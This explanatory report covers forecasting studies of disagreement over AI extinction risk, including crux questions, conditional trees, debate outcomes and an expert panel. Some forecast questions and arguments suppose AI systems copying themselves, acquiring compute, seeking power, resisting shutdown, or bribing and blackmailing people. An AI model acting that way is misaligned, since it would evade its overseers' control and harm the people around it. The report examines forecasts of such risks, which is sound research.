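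Nearly all of that point comes from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing. If they do find the abilities, Blake's estimate hardly changes and Yael becomes more worried, so the pair would end up further apart. The typical skeptic would respond more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. A positive finding would even reassure some concerned participants, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time.

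In late 2026 the question has four years left to run. AI agents have become far better at long software tasks since 2023, so it is easier to imagine a model that could copy itself or obtain computing power. But a positive answer requires all three abilities, shown in the real world or in a close simulation. The evaluators set their own standard for what counts as effective, and if they disagree, a panel of experts has to work out what most evaluators believe. After a series of partial demonstrations, the two camps might disagree about whether the event had happened.

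### What mattered to each camp

The question about their own peers ranked first for both camps among the questions for 2030, but the rankings below it differed. The table gives median answers for selected questions. "Share" is the percent of maximum VOI.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Share | Skeptics: chance | Risk if yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between major powers lasting a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
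| A convincing theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Forecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction | 40% | 25% | 0.00% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that sought power | 30% | 30% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| An AI swings an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.03% |
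| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.00% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

The concerned camp cared most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its median forecast would fall from 25% to 2% if most people who had studied the problem carefully thought that some solution should work in principle. The median skeptic's forecast would not change. A panel chosen by the concerned camp would decide whether such a solution existed, so skeptics had little reason to trust its answer.

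Skeptics were more interested in lethal technology and in AI systems that had visibly tried to gain power. A technology able to kill everyone would remove one of their main objections. Many also doubted that AI would seek power unless someone told it to. If an AI took over a bank account or weapons system on its own, they would have evidence that theoretical arguments did not provide.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from peers' opinions, the camps shared no top cruxes. That conclusion depends on ranking questions by VOI instead of percent of maximum. The evaluators' question ranks eighth for the skeptics by median VOI but second by median percent of maximum, which would make it a leading crux for both sides. The skeptics' forecasts differed so widely that the choice of measure strongly affects whose answers determine the ranking.

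Chance also affects the order, because each camp had only 11 people. FRI repeatedly drew random samples from each camp, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions again each time. The concerned camp's leading questions usually stayed near the top. Most of the skeptics' ranking was noise, although their top question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples.

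### Why growth, milestones and red flags scored low

Six questions, including whether AI would help push average US growth to 4%, had no value for the median person in either camp. Some participants pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s, so reaching that rate again would not be surprising. Others thought such growth could mean either that AI was becoming dangerously capable or that people were controlling it well enough to profit from it.

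The question about 15% growth in world output by 2070 was the most informative one for the concerned camp, at 8.9% of the maximum, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both camps, ten people would become more worried if it happened, eight would become less worried and four neither. The camps also disagreed about whether it would happen, with a median forecast of 43% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics. For the median pair, the question was a divergent crux, meaning that the answer was expected to widen the gap between them. This was because six of the 11 concerned participants saw explosive growth as reassuring, while the skeptics doubted it would happen.

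Most capability milestones were uninformative to participants because both camps already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. For example, both camps thought it likely that a program would write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and the median skeptic's risk estimate would not change if one did. The camps disagreed more about what would happen after AI outperformed people at most mental work.

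Mathematics now provides a real example, because one flash question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or another famous open problem by 2030. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one in September. In 2023 the skeptics had put the probability of a yes on the flash question at 20% and the concerned camp had put it at 10%, but neither camp's median member had expected to become more worried if it happened.

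A question on a promising topic could also fail because of its wording. Both camps thought instrumental convergence was important, but a flash question requiring four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another thought the answer would depend almost entirely on who was judging. The evaluators' question, which covered similar behaviour but required abilities that would work outside the laboratory, became the best shared crux.

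Events that would greatly increase someone's forecast, which FRI calls red flags, often scored badly for a different reason. Skeptics thought they were unlikely to happen. The median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters, but that skeptic gave the disasters only a 0.25% chance. Skeptics have to think such events improbable if their forecasts are consistent. Someone at 0.1% who would move to 1.3% after an event can give it at most a 7.7% chance, since 0.077 × 1.3% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

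VOI is therefore useful for choosing which questions to follow in general, but it is a poor guide to which warnings deserve a prepared response. A government deciding what to do if an AI kills thousands of people needs to know how far the risk would then rise, even if the event is unlikely.

FRI also calculated how much each camp should expect the other to learn, using one side's P(C) and the other side's conditional forecasts. By the concerned camp's estimate, the evaluators' question would teach the median skeptic about 120 times as much as the skeptics expected. FRI suggests that such large differences are opportunities for bets, because each side expects the other to be surprised.

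### Conditional trees

From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI tried a different way of finding cruxes. Its staff interviewed 21 experts, most of them in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then looked for events that had at least a 10% chance and would substantially raise that probability. They usually chose one event for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event conditional on the earlier ones. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows a revised risk at the end of every branch. FRI offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the best questions.

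The staff turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skeptical forecasters, all from the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute on each, and FRI used their answers, among other criteria, to choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list, while 11 concerned experts answered random subsets. The highest-scoring questions from the interviews were these:

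| Event | Forecasters' average percent of maximum | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response does not reduce the danger | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems deny many people access to money, votes, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
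| Heavy spending on AI by 2070, with alignment still very difficult and little political attention to safety | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI by 2070 that is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

As in the 2023 study, skeptical forecasters learned most from questions about visible harm, and concerned experts learned most from questions about alignment. But a few people's answers account for much of the results in the table. One forecaster gave the event involving money, votes and travel a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25% of the maximum, and without it the forecasters' average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

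McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, another public forecasting site. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the eight forecasters, a statistically significant difference. However, the comparison favours the interview questions because the same forecasters had helped choose the shorter list, whereas FRI had picked the websites' questions for their popularity. Users of those sites can also forecast whatever interests them, whether or not it bears on extinction.

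The project also examined how several events together would affect a forecast, a question the 2023 study had left open. Seven of the forecasters considered all 16 combinations of outcomes for four leading questions. On average, they estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Several cruxes together can therefore matter far more than any single one, but forecasters have to estimate the risk for every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added question.

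In August 2024, FRI opened the method to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that includes the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators. Users can also forecast extinction conditional on each indicator. FRI considers the full process too laborious for most subjects and suggests shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

### Whether people can forecast conditionally

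All these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there is little evidence that they do. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition never occurs, and even if it does occur, the outcome for humanity may still be 70 years away.

Participants' answers were unstable even within the eight weeks. The concerned camp's median forecast of catastrophe following two escalating AI disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after an hour's thought on a more carefully worded version of the question. An event that had looked like a serious warning now looked mildly reassuring. Individual answers to the later version ranged from 6% to 90%. The skeptics' median forecast after a positive finding by evaluators rose from 0.25% to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study, shows that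 some people's overall risk estimate differed from question to question. Because FRI calculated the missing conditional forecast from that estimate, any error in it carries over into VOI.

People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When a question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might picture an AI defying a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures a harmless program that only technically meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would respond identically to any particular incident. More precise wording can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

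A conditional forecast can reflect what an event would imply about the world as well as what it would cause. Strict AI laws might make a catastrophe less likely, but a government might pass them only after something frightening had happened. A participant who believes the laws help could therefore sensibly become more worried on hearing of them. Most participants seem to have taken into account everything the event would imply, so their answers show which news would change their minds, but not which policies would reduce the risk.

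One way to isolate a cause is to specify more of the background, such as whether an accident came before the law. Ten yes-or-no details would create 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a computer. Alexander reports that FRI tested AI forecasters in about 2025 and found them much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. FRI is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the difference. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what would have happened. Human forecasters could take the same test, which would make it possible to score their conditional forecasts.

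Most people in the 2023 study predicted that their estimate of the risk would hardly change if AI solved a famous mathematical problem. AI has since solved one, so FRI could now run a simpler check by asking them whether their estimate changed.

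## Why participants moved so little

Eight weeks of debate closed less than a tenth of the gap between the two camps, measured in log odds. Many explanations of this result mainly explain why the camps disagreed in the first place. A full explanation also has to account for why debate did so little to narrow the gap, since people who disagree about how fast AI will advance might still change their minds readily once they talk.

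### Whether the camps understood each other

If each camp had been arguing against a caricature, a clearer account of the other side's case might have moved it. At the end of the project, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers into themes, so readers can compare the case each camp made for itself with its opponents' version:

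| Argument | Listed by its own side | Listed by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk** | | |
| Many things would all have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is very hard | Yes | Yes |
| Theory counts for little without real examples | Yes | Yes |
| People can probably control dangerous AI | Yes | Yes |
| Little evidence suggests that AI would want to harm people | Yes | No |
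| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| **For higher risk** | | |
| Base rates are a poor guide to something so new | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is very fast | Yes | Yes |
| AIs with many different goals would seek resources and power | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard technical problem | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |
| Many things would all have to go right for people to survive | Yes | No |

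The lists match on nine of the 12 arguments, and the mismatches are smaller than they look. One concerned participant did write that killing everyone probably requires an AI that actively wants to, and another praised the skeptics' point about how long it takes to fit AI into the economy. The skeptics left out an argument that is the opposite of their own favourite, but Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who listed it.

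The skeptics also attributed to the concerned camp the argument that even an unlikely disaster calls for caution if it would be bad enough, though that camp seldom made it. A skeptic can accept this argument completely without changing a forecast, because it is a reason to act on a low probability.

This was a fairly weak test of understanding because FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched, and a participant could write "alignment is hard" without being able to explain why. Some participants complained that the other camp misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with their opponents, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

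The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a harder test, the ideological Turing test. Each participant would write the other camp's case, and members of that camp would try to tell the imitations from genuine statements. One skeptic, Blake, did summarise the concerned camp's arguments in character, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". The survey makes gross misunderstanding unlikely, but it can't rule out that a deeper kind of understanding takes longer to reach, a possibility Rosenberg and colleagues accept.

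### Different timetables

Both camps thought AI would probably outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But the skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, with three of them answering "never", while the concerned camp's was 2045.

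Rosenberg and colleagues read the skeptics' explanations and called three of them to ask why they expected such a long delay. Skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks would be important and hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, which would make it hard for an AI to control resources. Two doubted that AI could learn much more from text alone. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The concerned camp replied that an AI could act through computer systems, or through people it bribed or blackmailed. They also expected AI that matched human researchers to speed up its own development.

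The camps were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of harms over 1,000 years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives below 4 out of 10. These were the median forecasts:

| When AI first causes severe harm | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
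| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

FRI subtracted the last row from 100% to get its headline figures, a 40% chance of severe harm according to the concerned camp and 30% according to the skeptics. These figures are rough. The skeptics' first three figures add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, which can happen because each is a separate median. The camps still differed, since at least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding severe harm than the median skeptic did.

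Most of the narrowing between the camps comes from the wider definition of harm rather than the longer period. At the end of the study, the camps were 5.34 apart in log odds on existential catastrophe by 2100. On the wider set of harms by 2100 they were 1.88 apart, and extending the period to 1,000 years reduced this to 0.44. The skeptics' 7.6% forecast for the wider set by 2100 consisted almost entirely of harms short of extinction. Their median forecast was 0.02% for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 and 0.01% for AI causing it by accident, compared with 12% and 3% in the concerned camp. Since the forecasts beyond 2100 cover the whole set of harms, they don't show whether the skeptics expected extinction in later centuries or only great suffering.

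Timing helps explain why some arguments had no effect. James, a skeptic, told a concerned participant that the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Persuading him that AI could eventually kill everyone would not raise a forecast that stops at 2100. But timing is not the whole explanation, because the 2022 tournament's superforecasters still gave extinction from AI only a 1% chance when they assumed AGI would exist by 2070.

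### Slow change and long arguments

Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime. The concerned participants, thinking of what humans had done to large mammals, found it extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

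The camps also built their forecasts differently. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the skeptics' method "default-success" and the concerned camp's "default-failure". A skeptic lists what would have to happen for humanity to die out: someone builds a superintelligent AI, it develops dangerous goals, nobody stops it, and it kills everyone. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A concerned participant lists what would have to happen for humanity to survive: researchers solve alignment, every developer uses the solution, and people stay in control afterwards. With the same 50% chance at each step, humanity has a 12.5% chance of surviving, so the risk is 87.5%.

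These two forecasters are equally unsure about every step on their lists. They reach opposite conclusions because they assume different outcomes if any step fails. Three skeptics named the long chain of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other camp.

The camps' views about AI's goals depended on how far they trusted theory. Skeptics argued that a powerful AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require killing everyone. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15% and thought some other skeptics would call that high. Blake noted that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to wipe them out. The concerned camp answered that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might want the resources they use or see them as a threat. Blake told a concerned participant in a call that "reality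 usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis such as mathematics.

A study of public debate also suggests that people disagree mainly about how the world works and what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair of speakers contradicted each other. Of the basic disagreements, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts were 39% of the premises.

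Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists with opposite views on how dangerous AI is, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, which may be why exchanging information does so little to settle them.

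The podcast study cannot show whether any of its speakers would have changed their minds, since most of the pairs never debated each other. Language models also made the comparisons. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models had classified the disagreements. The results only slightly support the skeptics' complaint about long arguments. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

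A difference in worldview convincingly describes the FRI debate, but it may be just another name for the disagreement. To explain the disagreement, it should also predict what the same people think about other subjects. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence that it does, because participants who worried about AI also tended to worry about nuclear war and pandemics.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not know where the difference comes from. In its announcement, FRI noted that skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who may have needed diligence to earn that title.

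### Trusted peers

For both camps, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned camp, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own forecast from 25% to 6% if it happened.

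Each camp gave much less weight to the other's authorities than to its own. The superforecasters' change of mind was worth 1.15% of the largest possible value of information to the median skeptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. The alignment researchers' was worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts. Gus thought that if the researchers' reasoning was unconvincing now, a later change of mind might be unconvincing too, depending on why they had changed.

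Gus's answer points to the difference between deferring to people and treating their opinions as evidence. Someone who treats a colleague's change of mind as evidence should give it little further weight after learning and judging the reasons for it, whereas someone who defers would still give it weight. FRI thinks participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as evidence, but the forecasts fit both explanations because the questions did not specify why the peers would change their minds.

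If everyone in a camp waits for respected colleagues to move first, an argument from outside may not change anyone's forecast, even if several members privately find it impressive.

Experiments on persuasion can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who believed they had debated a human. But they gave their guess only after the debate, so they may have guessed "AI" because they had come to agree. A better test keeps the argument the same and changes what people believe about its source. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. Evidence can therefore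 change firmly held beliefs regardless of who seems to be presenting it. But conspiracy theories make claims about past events that people can check, whereas much of FRI's debate was about the distant future.

### When it is rational not to move

A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann seems to imply that the camps should have ended in agreement. He proved that two rational people who start from the same probabilities must have identical forecasts if their current forecasts and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

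Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One sees private evidence that triples the odds and announces 25%. The other sees different evidence that halves them and announces 5.3%. Each can work out from the other's announcement how strong the unseen evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both forecasters multiply the original odds by 3 and by ½ and arrive at 1 to 6, or 14.3%, without discussing what they saw.

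Now suppose they have the same evidence but started from 25% and 0.1%. Their announcements reveal nothing new about AI, so neither has a reason to change their forecast. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper about groups in which any member can act alone, calls identical starting points an especially doubtful assumption in real disputes. It adds that people may also struggle to make their honest forecasts common knowledge.

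FRI's camps met neither of the theorem's main conditions, because they started from different assumptions about how the world changes and didn't trust each other's reasoning. Some participants also gave inconsistent probabilities, so they were not the perfect reasoners the theorem describes. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people learn little new about the future of AI from reading each other's comments.

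However, different starting points do not completely justify barely moving, because a reasonable person should allow for the possibility that their own starting point is wrong. Suppose a skeptic at 0.12% gives the concerned camp's 20% forecast a 5% chance of being right. The weighted average is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, nine times the skeptic's original figure. To end at 0.12%, the skeptic could give the concerned camp at most a 0.6% chance of being right. A concerned participant who gives the skeptics a 5% chance would move only from 20% to 19%. These results depend on using an ordinary average, and averaging in log odds would require a much smaller change from the skeptic, but the calculation shows how much confidence a very low forecast requires.

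Under Bayes' rule, a familiar argument should also have little effect, because a person who has already taken it into account would be counting it twice if they changed their forecast on hearing it again. If the skeptics had judged the arguments correctly in the 2022 tournament, only new arguments or new evidence should have moved them in 2023.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides a comparison. Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers in FRI's question, spoke for 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate that AI would cause extinction or permanently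 disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In log odds, that is a rise of about 0.26, close to the average distance by which FRI's concerned camp fell in eight weeks. Most of the people who moved had not known the subject well:

| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
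| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People with more knowledge did not start with significantly higher or lower estimates, so different starting points cannot easily explain the pattern. Bayes' rule would predict this pattern if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. But the organisers asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, and people who had just been impressed by the arguments may have decided they had known little before. The result for experts is also based on only two people.

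The study is weak evidence that good arguments move people in general. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. The study had no control group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The audience also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which excluded the government action that had reassured several of FRI's concerned participants. Kestin and Soares cite people's increased confidence as a sign that they had genuinely changed their minds, but social pressure or a skilled speaker could also make people more confident.

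Many of the tournament's superforecasters were apparently new to the arguments, but that alone did not make them more worried. They heard skeptical replies from their teammates as well as the case for concern, and interest in AI was not their reason for volunteering. The Harvard audience may therefore have moved partly because it already took the danger seriously.

### Motivated reasoning

People may also resist an argument because changing their minds would be unpleasant. A researcher who has built a career on warning about AI, or a forecaster known for dismissing exaggerated fears, may lose status or friends by switching sides. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people's wishes influence how they judge evidence.

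Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the 2022 tournament mainly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People can do this out of habit, even if they don't want a particular answer. The temptation to do this should be greater for distant questions, because an embarrassing result is further away. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

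Both findings have more innocent explanations. If AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people, a sincere forecaster should expect a few fairly ordinary years and then a disaster. Someone who works mostly with worried colleagues may also easily overestimate how common that worry is. The findings concern only one side, although a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% is equally safe from embarrassment until 2100.

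More than half of the concerned participants in the 2023 study became less worried, which doesn't fit the idea that people were simply defending their camps. But those who attributed this change to governments and the public didn't have to admit that the skeptics had been right about AI itself.

Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations give similarly ambiguous accounts of why they did not change their views. One told Isch and colleagues that the data had supported their own model, so they had nothing to change, while the other team had been "slow to come around". A biased scientist could have given this answer, but so could one who had been right. A second participant said the results had not been statistically significant in either direction. A third thought people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider".

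### An experiment to separate the explanations

More debates like FRI's would not show which explanation is right, because most of the explanations predict the same small movement. An experiment would have to change one possible cause at a time, with randomly chosen groups of participants. It would also need a control group. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
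|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Train some participants until they can write the other camp's case convincingly | They move more than people who spend the same time in ordinary debate |
| Timing | Have some participants assume the same date for superhuman AI | The gap nearly closes |
| Worldview | Ask the same people about unrelated subjects that also involve long theoretical arguments | They divide in the same way |
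| Distrust of the other camp | Present the same argument as coming from a colleague or an opponent | It has more effect when it seems to come from a colleague |
| Deference | Give everyone the same reasons, and tell some that their peers have changed their forecasts | The peers' forecasts still have an effect |
| Familiar arguments | Give some people arguments they know and others new evidence | Only the new evidence moves them |
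| Motivated reasoning | Give people equally strong evidence for and against their view | They move further when the evidence is welcome |

The last comparison resembles the matched political claims that Bowes and colleagues used. It needs an extra precaution when participants already have strong views. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a mistake, so an unbiased person may reasonably give it less weight. Participants should therefore rate a study's method, and say how much each possible result would change their views, before they learn the result. If they then lower their rating of the method only when the result contradicts their views, motivated reasoning becomes the more likely explanation.

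Twenty-two people would be too few for a control group and seven tests. Even the tournament's original 169 participants would leave only about 21 people in each group. Researchers would do better to test one or two explanations at a time. They should also recruit both worried and unworried people from the superforecasters and the experts.

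## Standing panels that ask both groups repeatedly

The debates of 2022 and 2023 had no control group, so nobody knows how much the participants would have changed their views if they had only read the news. The closest substitute is FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions and has begun repeating some of them, without having the groups rebut each other. The comparison is rough because the people and most of the questions differ from those in the debates. FRI launched the panel publicly in November 2025, with plans to run it for three years, and had completed ten surveys, or "waves", by July 2026.

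### Recruiting the panel

FRI wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Of the 4,013 candidates on its lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Panelists could also recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations. In the first three waves, 339 experts responded: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

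When so few people accept, those who do may not be typical of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18%. They corrected for this with raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weight of each answer until the sample matches the invited group on several traits at once. The main results hardly changed, but raking cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded. If economists who find AI exciting were more likely to join, the weighted panel would still overrepresent them.

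Experts can earn $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, and FRI adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. A typical survey has five or six questions. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, and experts in 25%. It is hard to keep busy people on such a panel. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third.

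When a question asks for a quantity, panelists usually give a middle forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues use these to separate how much of the spread in a group's forecasts comes from each person's uncertainty and how much comes from disagreement between people. The total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual averages. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. The average individual variance is (25 + 225)/2 = 125, and the variance between their two averages is 100, so individual uncertainty accounts for 125/225, or 56%, of the total.

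Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. If a debate brought every expert to the same central forecast but left them as unsure as before, about half the variance would remain.

### Where the groups agree

*Introducing LEAP*, FRI's launch announcement, compares forecasts from the first three waves on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69% of these forecasts, predicted less progress in 26%, and predicted more in 4%. The public differed from experts much more often, predicting less progress in 71% of forecasts.

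Finding that the two groups are "indistinguishable" is weaker evidence than finding that they agree. With only 60 superforecasters, a statistical test can miss a moderate difference, especially when the experts disagree so widely. The top quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave it 30% or less.

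The experts' professions explained almost none of this. FRI compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on each question. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the common belief that economists doubt AI progress while company employees expect too much of it, although the panel had relatively few people from the leading laboratories.

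The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the fourth wave, again found that the two groups made similar forecasts and that experts expected more progress where they differed. By the spring of 2026, however, superforecasters gave the more aggressive forecasts on some of the broadest questions. The table gives median forecasts from waves one to four, wave eight, and wave nine. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave.

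| Question | Wave | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, end of 2030 | 1–3 | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 1–3 | 25% | 45% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, end of 2030 | 4 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Share of recruits at top technology companies with up to a year's experience, end of 2040 | 4 | 7.8% | 10% |
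| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 8 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year of artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 8 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 9 | 62% | 70% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 9 | 50% | 50% |

The last question shows how much a resolution criterion can matter. Two days after the ninth survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

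### The error in the scenario question

One question in the first wave was easy to misread, and FRI misreported the answers. Panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. FRI's first report presented these predicted shares of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

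A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed this problem in FRI's LEAP survey, and the blogger titotal raised it with FRI and worked through the consequences. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, separates the question FRI asked from the two it reported.

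In an example based on titotal's, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If rapid progress happens, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. FRI scores such answers by squared error, so 36% is the best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the likelier case. The same belief can therefore produce an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how the forecaster reads the question and which scoring rule they have in mind.

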